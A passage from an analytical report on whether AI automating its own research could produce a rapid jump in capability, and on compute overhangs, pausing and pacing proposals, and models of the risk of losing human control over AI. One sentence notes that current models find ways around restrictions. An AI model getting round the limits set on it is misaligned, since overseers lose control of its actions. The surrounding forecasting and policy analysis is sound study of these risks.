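None of these gains happens within a year of AI taking over software research, but the fastest 12 months start later. With r at 1.5, efficiency rises a thousandfold between about the seventh month and the nineteenth. It would also rise that much in the first year if AI had already made software progress 1.5 times as fast before taking over completely.

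Chan and colleagues get a similar result using three fields of AI research, in which central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9. The averages are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling of efficiency takes about 76% as long as the one before. They put the first doubling at 4.5 months, a pace of a little over 6x a year. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast, so a year's progress at today's pace would take five weeks. By then efficiency has risen about 360-fold, still short of a thousandfold.

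The weak point in this calculation is λ. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, which implies that each new researcher makes the others more productive. The estimates come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Ho and Whitfill, who wrote it, consider a λ above 1 unrealistic but hope that the ratio r is more reliable. With the same r and λ set to 1, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 23 months instead of 17. If λ were 0.5 and r were 1.5, a thousandfold gain would take 2.3 years. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but λ has a large effect on how fast.

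The equation also fails when extrapolated too far. With r at 1.5, it gives infinite efficiency two months after the thousandfold mark. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, though nobody knows how far away those limits are. The equation may describe the first few doublings fairly well but the last ones poorly.

### Do ideas become harder to find too quickly?

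In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made an early empirical case that feedback from the loop could overcome diminishing returns. Later evidence leans weakly the same way. To estimate r, Ho and Whitfill compared growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of published papers, their measure of research effort. They also tried a measure based on OpenAI's staff and compute spending. From 2022 to 2025, its compute spending grew about 3.7x a year and its staff about 2.3x. When they gave compute two-thirds of the weight, research inputs grew slightly faster than software efficiency, so r was just under 1.

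The table shows these results alongside two others, one by Davidson and Thomas Houlden and one by Ege Erdil and colleagues. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects both.

| Evidence | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, by papers | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Computer vision, by papers | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 |
| OpenAI's staff and compute | about 0.96 | none given |
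| Computer vision, Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess, Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.5–1.1 |

Only the estimate for language models has a range entirely above 1, but it counts research effort only from papers on language models, which leaves out useful work from other fields. For example, the transformer uses residual connections, an idea that owes much to computer vision. Ho and Whitfill think that a broader count might show research effort growing more slowly, which would mean the true r is higher. They also had only an average rate of software progress rather than a measurement for each year.

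A more serious problem for an explosion on fixed hardware is that all the evidence on language models comes from years when developers were rapidly adding chips. Some of the gains attributed to software may have needed that growth. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the historical gain in efficiency depended on scale, and Tadepalli calculates that the remainder is only about 9% a year. If that is all AI researchers could achieve without more chips, r would be about 0.1 and the loop would fade almost at once. This is the lowest estimate he uses, but it shows that the outcome depends heavily on how much software can improve without more chips, which past data can't settle.

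Other omissions could instead make estimates of r too low. Most estimates ignore improvements from post-training and from the tools around a model. They may also undervalue researchers' ability. A very large number of mediocre researchers might never produce what one brilliant researcher does, so a gain in ability could help research more than the same gain in numbers.

Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that fully automated research would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent overall pace, which includes growth in chips, though only software would supply the gain. Three years of progress is about 730x at 9x a year and about 43,000x at 35x a year, so a thousandfold rise is near the bottom of what they think likely. The percentages are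 guesses based on the wide range for r in the table.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts the assumption of sustained growth. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that a claim of long-lasting accelerating growth needs strong evidence, because growth in other fields has usually met diminishing returns and bottlenecks. He also notes that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only roughly linear gains at tasks such as chess and weather forecasting. AI capability scores also rise roughly linearly as compute grows exponentially.

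His objection is strongest against the idea that better training makes AI researchers proportionally more useful. Chan and colleagues assume this in their calculation but acknowledge that the assumption is questionable. The objection is weaker against reducing the compute needed to run each copy, because halving it doubles the number of copies the same chips can run. But the published estimates of r measure training efficiency, and it is unclear whether they also hold for running efficiency.

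### Experiments need chips

A million AI researchers who share the same chips may spend most of their time waiting for experiments. How much this limits research depends on what economists call the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, thinking can replace experiments well enough for research to keep growing with labour alone. If it is below 1, the supply of experiments caps research however many researchers there are.

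The ceiling depends heavily on this elasticity. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a formula with an elasticity of about 0.83, in which unlimited, superintelligent AI labour makes software progress about 30 times as fast. If experiments and labour have equal weight in that formula, an elasticity of 0.5 gives a ceiling of twice the present pace.

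Even a high ceiling on research effort can turn an explosion into a sharp burst followed by a slowdown. Suppose unlimited AI labour raises research effort 30-fold on the first day, and chips then prevent any further rise. If ideas become harder to find as quickly as in the r = 1.5 example, efficiency rises tenfold in about five weeks, a hundredfold in seven months and a thousandfold in nearly three years.

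Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily replace workers with compute will buy more compute per worker. In their first model the elasticity is 2.58, so AI labour could largely make up for a lack of chips.

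The paper's second model measures experiments by how many near-frontier training runs a company can carry out. As frontier models grow, each useful experiment requires more compute. Better algorithms don't help, because they improve the experiments and the final training run equally. In this model the elasticity is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

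The data can't show which model is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute every year. They warn that this assumption could badly distort the second estimate, because it implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed.

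The disagreement is about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss shows that some extrapolation works, but small runs can miss algorithms that help mainly at large scale. To remove the bottleneck, AI systems would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small runs, or find improvements that need few experiments.

A middle case is still unfavourable to an explosion. If labour can partly replace compute and compute accounts for two-thirds of research spending, Ho and Whitfill calculate that the effective r is a third of each estimate, so even the 1.9 for language models falls to about 0.6. This is the strongest quantitative objection to the loop, though the spending share comes largely from OpenAI's 2024 budget and the calculation assumes it stays constant.

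Data could be another bottleneck. Chan and colleagues report that internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace beyond 2028. In coding and mathematics, models can learn from their own attempts because a computer can check the answers. AI research also gives fairly quick feedback, but biology depends more on slow and costly experiments. A software explosion might therefore produce systems that are much better at AI research than at designing medicines or weapons.

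### Tasks that AI cannot do

The equation for r assumes that AI does all the research. Tadepalli instead models a period in which people still do part of it. He distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute. An explosion requires both to grow fast enough.

If only efficiency grows, the tasks that only people can do limit the speed of research. Suppose AI does 90% of tasks instantly, and all the human researchers move to the remaining 10%. Research becomes at most ten times as fast if every task is essential. If tasks can partly substitute for one another, as Tadepalli assumes, the limit is about 370 times until AI learns more tasks. If only capability grows, the developer has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

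He estimates capability growth from METR's time horizons. Longer tasks make up a shrinking share of the total work across METR's tasks, and he estimates that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. After allowing for the part of this growth that came from more compute, he puts the returns on capability at about 3.5, well above the threshold of 1.

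Tadepalli estimates that efficiency, the work AI does with a given amount of compute, grows about 2.5x a year while research staff grow about 2.4x, so the returns are only 1.07. He then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges, and an explosion occurred in 49% of them. He stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges reflect noisy and scattered estimates rather than known odds.

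Knowing the exact rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all five other inputs would remove only 24%. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but one occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Better measurements of how quickly models come to need less compute for the same performance would therefore improve forecasts more than another benchmark of research skill.

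An explosion in this model could also be too gradual to count as a jump. If r were 1.07 in the earlier calculation, a thousandfold gain in efficiency would take three years and make progress only about 1.6 times as fast. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, but r must be well above 1 to produce a thousandfold gain within about a year.

The model leaves out the compute that experiments need, so it doesn't answer Whitfill and Wu's objection. It also leaves out the possibility of AI choosing research directions far better than any person, which could make an explosion more likely. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* also considers links between research fields and how higher output can fund more research. According to Chan and colleagues, it finds that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle lead to an explosion even if some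 tasks remain hard to automate. Unlike a feedback loop running on fixed chips, this one includes new hardware, so part of it would be limited by the speed of manufacturing.

### Has the loop become self-sustaining?

People use the term "recursive self-improvement" for anything from programmers using AI tools to a runaway explosion. METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a note by two co-authors of a longer economics paper with the same title, attributes much of the confusion to these differing definitions. The longer paper, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, focuses on self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI speeds up progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Chan and colleagues cite it as concluding that AI's contribution to research was not yet large enough to sustain such acceleration, though newer systems were probably getting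 close.

Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold for acceleration doesn't contradict them. The company was still adding chips, and people still directed the research. Progress can double in speed under those conditions even if it would fade once the company stopped adding chips and staff.

Company data give reasons for both excitement and doubt. Anthropic reports that in August 2026 AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work under only broad human supervision, up from 1% in March. But AI may be taking over the easiest work first, and the remaining tasks may limit the overall pace of research. Ramez Naam, who also questioned the size of the Mythos Preview jump, read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can finish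 in hours or days. Flat results on difficult tasks are good evidence that full automation has not arrived, but weaker evidence of how soon it might.

Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, a newsletter essay, accepts that models will become central to AI development but expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential. Its author thinks that adding agents and compute to a problem brings increasing repetition and waste, which means a λ well below 1 in the equation. If the rate at which ideas become harder to find stays the same, a lower λ also lowers r, so enough waste would stop the acceleration. Past data can't rule this out, because nobody has observed a research workforce of millions, human or artificial.

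### Training time and the systems in between

The equations assume that every improvement helps with research immediately. In practice, a large training run can take three months or more, and a discovery that requires a new model is of little use until training ends. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord finds that with this delay, growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time needed for each cycle of the loop rapidly approaches zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential, which would be enough for a thousandfold gain.

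More intelligence doesn't shorten a test that takes a fixed time. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents that chose experiments one at a time. A better agent chose promising experiments more often but waited just as long for each result. An agent that deliberately picked the best option 90% of the time was never more than nine times as fast as one that did so 10% of the time. The simulation doesn't allow parallel experiments. AI researchers could run some in parallel, but on fixed hardware each would get less compute.

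Training time also affects the number of systems that testers can examine on the way to a thousandfold gain. Suppose r is 1.5 and progress starts at 6x a year, as before, but discoveries help with research only once a new model is ready. The table gives the results for different intervals between models.

| Time between models | Time to pass a thousandfold gain | New models on the way | Largest step |
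|---|---|---|---|
| None (the smooth equation) | 18 months | no separate models | no steps |
| 1 month | 22 months | 22 | 2.7x |
| 3 months | 27 months | 9 | 5x |
| 6 months | 36 months | 6 | 11x |

Longer intervals between models slow the explosion but make its last steps larger. With three-month intervals, the first step multiplies effective compute by 1.5, and every step but the last stays below the fourfold limit in Anthropic's 2024 policy. With six-month intervals, the last model has 11 times the effective compute of the one before. The largest steps come at the end, when the models are most capable and an unexpected ability could do the most damage.

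Developers could shorten the intervals by repeatedly improving the same model through post-training. This would produce more intermediate systems but leave less time to examine each one. Anthropic wanted about a month for a comprehensive assessment in 2024, so a developer that produced a new model every month would have to test continuously. Testing a model in a week-long session would take up about a quarter of that month, and studying the results would take more time. A developer could wait for the tests to finish before using each model for research, but that would lengthen the intervals again.

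By AI Impacts' measure, this thousandfold gain would fall short of a ten-year discontinuity. At 6x a year, it represents 3.9 years of software progress, so achieving it in 1.5 years would put software about 2.4 years ahead of the old trend.

Effective compute could therefore grow continuously in the equations, with only six models between today's systems and ones with a thousand times as much. The gain would also be hard to see from outside, because a company could use all six models for its own research before releasing any. For this reason, Chan and colleagues propose that governments require AI companies to report how much of their research AI does, and consider independent tests of new systems before companies use them internally.

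## Jumps after a pause: stored compute and proposals to pace development

Some critics argue that pausing AI development would cause a sudden jump in capability rather than prevent one. Chip makers and researchers would keep working during the pause, and once it ended, a developer could put all the new chips and ideas into its next system at once. This backlog is usually called a compute overhang.

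### The case that a pause backfires

Like many supporters of a pause, Nora Belrose fears sudden AI takeoffs. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), she says she thinks they account for almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI, since they leave people little time to correct faults and no slightly weaker system to help. She expects progress to be gradual by default and worries that a pause would make it less so.

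Her main evidence is the falling price of computing. The performance of AI chips for a given price doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. If that continued, AI systems would be at least 16 times faster after a ten-year pause and 256 times faster after a twenty-year one. Most proposals for a pause don't restrict hardware research, which is politically harder to stop because the same chips have many other uses. If a government lifted the pause all at once, developers could use all of these improvements immediately.

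Belrose accepts that a gradual restart would be better, but doesn't think it would solve the problem, because the hardware developers could legally use would still improve faster than it would have without a pause. She also doubts that politicians would follow a careful schedule, since she expects a partisan fight over when to lift the pause, with little connection to the state of safety research.

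She also doubts that alignment researchers would use the time well, because they would have to test their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4. Before GPT-3, they had no general-purpose systems to study and worked mostly on theory, which in her view achieved very little. Her objection was reasonable in 2023, but it is weaker now that models work for days and find ways around restrictions, because researchers would have plenty to study during a pause.

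### How much a pause stores

By Belrose's figure for chip prices, the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, a gain of about 32% a year, so a thousandfold rise from falling prices alone would take 25 years. Training compute has grown much faster because companies have also spent more each year. The size of the overhang therefore depends on whether companies keep buying chips, or at least saving money for them, while they can't use them for larger training runs.

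Suppose they do, and that frontier training compute would normally grow 5x a year, slightly faster than Heim and Koessler's estimate of 4x. After a pause of *t* years, developers could train a system with 5^t times as much compute as the last one before the pause. If researchers also keep improving algorithms, effective compute builds up faster. The table shows how much builds up with no algorithmic progress, with the common estimate of 3x a year, and with the 6x that Ho and colleagues estimate.

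| Length of pause | Chips only (5x a year) | Chips and 3x algorithms | Chips and 6x algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 6% | 11% | 14% |
| 6 months | 2.2x | 3.9x | 5.5x |
| 1 year | 5x | 15x | 30x |
| 2 years | 25x | 225x | 900x |
| Time to reach 1,000x | 4.3 years | 2.6 years | 2.0 years |

Only a pause of years could store up a thousandfold rise in effective compute. The two right-hand columns probably overstate the danger, because researchers who can't do large training runs may find fewer improvements, particularly if most gains depend on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found. But any improvements they did find would be untested at full size, and a developer might combine several years' worth of them in a single run.

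Whether the backlog leaves people worse off depends on how much safeguards can improve during the pause. Suppose safeguards take six months to catch up with a new system and can be developed only for systems that already exist. If effective compute grows 15x a year, the newest systems normally have 3.9x the effective compute of the latest systems that safeguards have caught up with. A six-month pause closes that gap, but if developers then use the whole backlog at once, the gap returns to 3.9x. After a one-year pause it would be 15x, which is worse than if nobody had paused.

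A pause has a very different result if people can prepare for systems that don't exist yet. It gives them time to protect model weights better, build vaccine factories, pass laws or learn to understand what happens inside a model, and most of that work would still be useful after development restarts. People who disagree about pauses often disagree about how much of this work is possible without stronger models.

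### Why the restart might be gradual

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), by Zach Stein-Perlman, identifies two conditions for a pause to cause rapid progress later. The restriction must end suddenly, or developers must evade it. Progress must also be able to catch up to where it would have been without the pause. If it only resumes at its old rate, a one-year pause delays everything by a year and causes no jump.

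Stein-Perlman expects that after a pause, developers would partly catch up to where they would have been without it. A developer learns from each training run, so a run of 10²⁸ FLOP will go better if the company did one of 10²⁷ FLOP the year before. Progress also brings in revenue, investors and talented staff, which speed up later progress. A pause interrupts these feedback loops, so developers would probably restart from a weaker position than you would expect from the number of available chips.

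He recommends that governments decide in advance what will follow a limit on training compute. They could, for example, raise the limit gradually or replace it with safety audits of training runs. The earlier argument for trying a 100-fold increase before a 10,000-fold one also applies after a pause. If a one-year pause stored a 15-fold increase, developers could take it in two steps of about fourfold each and test a system after each step.

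After a pause, the pace of progress is harder to control than the size of each step. If the limit rises at twice the usual pace, clearing the backlog takes as long as the pause did. Progress would run at double speed for that whole period, and Anthropic treats that acceleration as a warning when AI causes it. This supports Belrose's point that even a staged restart would be faster than normal progress. A government could instead let the limit rise at the usual pace and accept that AI would stay a year behind its old path. That avoids any acceleration, but the government would have to keep the limit in place indefinitely, and enforcement gets harder as chips become cheaper and more plentiful.

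AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs for technologies that had jumped forward after a pause, and found no good example. The graphs came from AI Impacts' own study of discontinuities and from a database of 135 records of cost and production. A good example would have shown a steady trend, then a pause with an outside cause, and then rapid growth back to the old trend because some important input had improved in the meantime.

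The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 with the Second World War, and apart from one record in 1947 it didn't really resume until 1963. By then engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, and private buyers could get them. After someone put a jet engine in a car, the record rose very quickly for two years, but it didn't quite reach the old trend before stalling again. Few people spent much money on such cars, so this is a poor guide to an industry as important as AI.

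Fibre-optic cables also returned to trend after a pause, but the cause was technical, as engineers had to make three changes at once before the next generation would work. Prohibition in the United States looks like a better comparison because the government banned alcohol in 1920 and fully reversed the ban in 1933. AI Impacts couldn't find reliable price data, but people drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a forum discussion of the search, mentions that the US navy may have followed a somewhat similar pattern between the world wars, but none of the other great powers' navies did.

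AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift restrictions completely. In 1974, for example, American scientists halted experiments with recombinant DNA, then resumed them the next year under strict guidelines. Even a temporary ban can drive away investors and students. A ban also reduces demand for the technology's inputs, so those inputs improve more slowly. AI is one of the main uses of graphics chips and the only use of Google's specialised TPU chips, so a long pause would probably slow progress in both.

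One commenter on AI Impacts' blog replied that research is the bottleneck for many technologies, whereas for AI it may be compute, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not anyone pauses. Outside events also rarely stop a technology for years while its inputs keep improving, so the lack of examples in the search is only weak evidence about what would happen if they did. The argument about demand is stronger for a long pause than for a short one, because a company that expects to resume training in six months has little reason to cancel its chip orders.

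### When delay lowers or raises the risk

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, tries to calculate when delay makes people safer. The paper is one of four from November 2026 in which Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses the same model. It covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A developer divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. Its total compute, K, doubles every six months whatever it does. If *x* is the share that goes to capability research, then

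speed of progress = φ × √(xK)

Here φ is the productivity of research, which rises tenfold over the period because better models do research faster. Because of the square root, a developer needs four times as much research compute to double its speed. If it gives half its compute to capability research and 5% to safety, the period lasts 18 months.

The model measures danger as a hazard, the chance per month of an irreversible loss of human control over AI:

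hazard = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

The term *h* is the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world, and it builds up for as long as the model exists. *k* is the danger of each further gain in capability. The stock of safety knowledge, *S*, reduces both. A year of safety research at the usual level cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been.

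Delay therefore gives researchers more time to build up safety knowledge before stronger systems arrive, but it also exposes people for longer to the systems they already have. In the baseline of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, which corresponds to a total hazard of 1.39. From that starting point, an extra month of delay removes about 0.11 from the hazard through better safety knowledge and adds about 0.03 through longer exposure. If safety research taught nothing useful, delay would only add exposure and so increase the hazard.

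The model also includes an overhang, because compute keeps growing during a pause. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates that a developer that waits a year and then returns to its usual research share needs about 11 months for progress that would otherwise take 18. The faster progress therefore cancels about seven months of the delay. After a two-year wait, the same progress takes only six and a half months.

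However, a developer doesn't have to use the stored compute this way. After waiting a year, it could repeat the original 18-month path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety research. A regulator could require this. The overhang argument assumes that developers will put all their stored compute into capability, which is likely if they are racing but not inevitable.

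*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* applies this idea to a rule that limits the hazard to roughly 1% a month and allows no more than 12 months of delay. Without protection, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the limit, so safety knowledge must halve it nearly six times. Even a developer doing only safety research would need 2.9 months for each halving, or about 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research were only half as productive as the baseline assumes, no policy could meet both limits.

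If safety research is productive enough, a developer can meet both limits by doing that research first and then repeating the normal path. In one version of this plan, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that moving compute from customers to safety research could lower the probability from 75% to 51% without delaying any new capability.

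These percentages illustrate how the model works and are poor forecasts. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. Gan chose a value that makes a one-year pause at the start lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Both figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which gave the second for a system of outside risk assessments, not for a pause. The baseline therefore assumes that pausing helps a great deal. It also assumes that the danger ends when AI surpasses top experts, and that chip purchases don't slow during a pause.

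The model is also of limited use for judging jumps, because it leaves out the main reason to fear an overhang, which is the loss of intermediate systems to test. In the model, the danger of advancing depends on how much capability increases, not on how quickly or in how many steps. A single thousandfold step is therefore no more dangerous than five fourfold ones if safety knowledge is the same. Fast progress is risky only because less safety knowledge has built up by the time each capability arrives.

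### What the 2026 proposals would limit

Several proposals to "pace" AI development appeared in 2026, including the July letter *Pacing the Frontier* and Dario Amodei's September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Gan, Amodei argues that slowing capability gains could give researchers another year or two for alignment, testing and the study of what happens inside models. He thinks today's models have made such research far more productive than it was a few years ago. If compute and algorithms together kept improving at 15x a year, a complete halt of one to two years would store a 15x to 225x increase in effective compute, and a slowdown would store less.

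The AI Futures Project lists four more specific options, each of which limits something different.

| Option | Example | What inspectors would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All compute serves customers | That no compute trains or improves models |
| Minimum shares of compute | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | What each part of the compute is doing |
| Older models for research | AI research uses models at least nine months old | Which models researchers use |
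| Cap on risk | 1% existential risk per company per month | The level of risk itself |

The rule on older models acts most directly on the feedback loop in which AI improves AI, because each new model would have to wait before it could help build its successor. The cap on risk is closest to what people care about, but assessors can't measure that risk well. The cap is also less strict than it sounds, because if three companies each stayed at 1% a month, the chance of a catastrophe within a year would be about 30%.

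OpenAI and Anthropic have also paused parts of their own training, but only for weeks at a time. A two-week halt to all large training runs would store about 6% more compute, and a partial pause would store less, so these pauses carried almost no risk of an overhang. They also added little general safety knowledge. By Gan's figures, two weeks of extra safety research at the usual level lowers later hazards by about 4%, or by about 8% if the company moves all its capability-research compute into safety. The better reason for such a pause is to fix a particular problem, as when OpenAI stopped training and cut off its models' access to the internet.

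A company that slows down alone may also achieve little because its rivals keep going. In Gan's scenario with three competing companies, they finish the period in 18 months with a 75% probability of catastrophe. If one company almost stops its capability research, the others reduce theirs only from 50% of compute to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. A common rule that maximised the companies' joint returns would extend the period to 69 months and lower the probability to 6%, but companies could hardly follow such a rule if a rival country were close behind. If the rule can delay progress by no more than a year, the probability is still 47%.

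Opponents of pacing include President Trump and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Meta, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies agreed to internal safety controls, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not limit the speed of AI development. Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from getting ahead.

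Such audits could still lower the risk if they led companies to do more safety research, though companies might respond by moving faster. In Gan's scenario, raising every company's safety share from 5% to 25% of compute lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. The companies also raise the share of compute they spend on capability research from 50% to 75%, which cancels part of the benefit. The model leaves out customer revenue, which would discourage companies from taking so much compute away from paying users.

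### Pausing with a rival close behind

Opponents of pacing also warn that a country that restrains its own companies could lose its lead to another. Gan considers a rival that is six months behind and never slows down. If the leader stops completely, the rival needs about a year to catch up, because copying the leader's ideas gets harder as the gap closes. The table shows the probability of a catastrophe anywhere in the world under different policies in the leading country. The results depend heavily on whether the danger ends when the first country finishes (for example, because it can then protect everyone) or continues until both have finished.

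| Policy in the leading country | Danger ends with the first to finish | Danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 80% | 99% |
| One-year pause with extra safety research | 29% | 94% |
| One-year pause with all compute for customers | 71% | 96% |
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 41% | 86% |
| Research with older models | 87% | 97% |
| Monthly cap on risk | 97% | 99% |

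A pause in which companies only serve their customers is far less useful than one in which they do safety research. If the danger ends once either the leader or the rival finishes, two of the policies, a cap on risk and a rule on older models, raise the risk. Both slow the leader most towards the end, when systems are most dangerous, which gives the rival time to catch up with equally dangerous systems. If the danger lasts until both have finished, none of the policies in the table lowers the probability below 86%. A more extreme slowdown, in which the leader puts only 0.85% of its compute into capability research and 25% into safety, lowers it to 67%, but the rival catches up just as the leader finishes.

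A two-year pause by both countries lowers the probability to 7% if the danger ends when the first country finishes, but only to 79% if the danger lasts until both have finished. Stored compute also makes an agreement to pause harder to keep. A country that secretly resumed research on the first day of the pause would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. If it resumed after a year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7, because it would have many more chips. The longer the pause lasts, the less time its rival would have to notice and respond, even though neither country's AI has improved.

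In Gan's main example, both countries have good reason to keep the agreement for about 19 months. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth to them. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts 32 months, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement never starts. If the rival is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader, it could catch up within 4.4 months at the start, which is too soon for an agreement at the baseline cost. The exact dates mean little, because Gan had to invent the values that the two governments place on safety and power. The finding that the time to respond shrinks is more reliable, because it follows from compute growing while both countries' AI stands still.

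This is a serious problem for long pauses. Under Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres throughout. Gan suggests that both countries could keep such an agreement going longer if they also committed to the same safety research, which in the main example extends it from 19 to 25 months. They could also limit the number of new chips, so that the overhang would grow more slowly and the time to respond would shrink more slowly. But this would leave less compute for safety research and require them to restrict an industry that most proposals for a pause leave alone.
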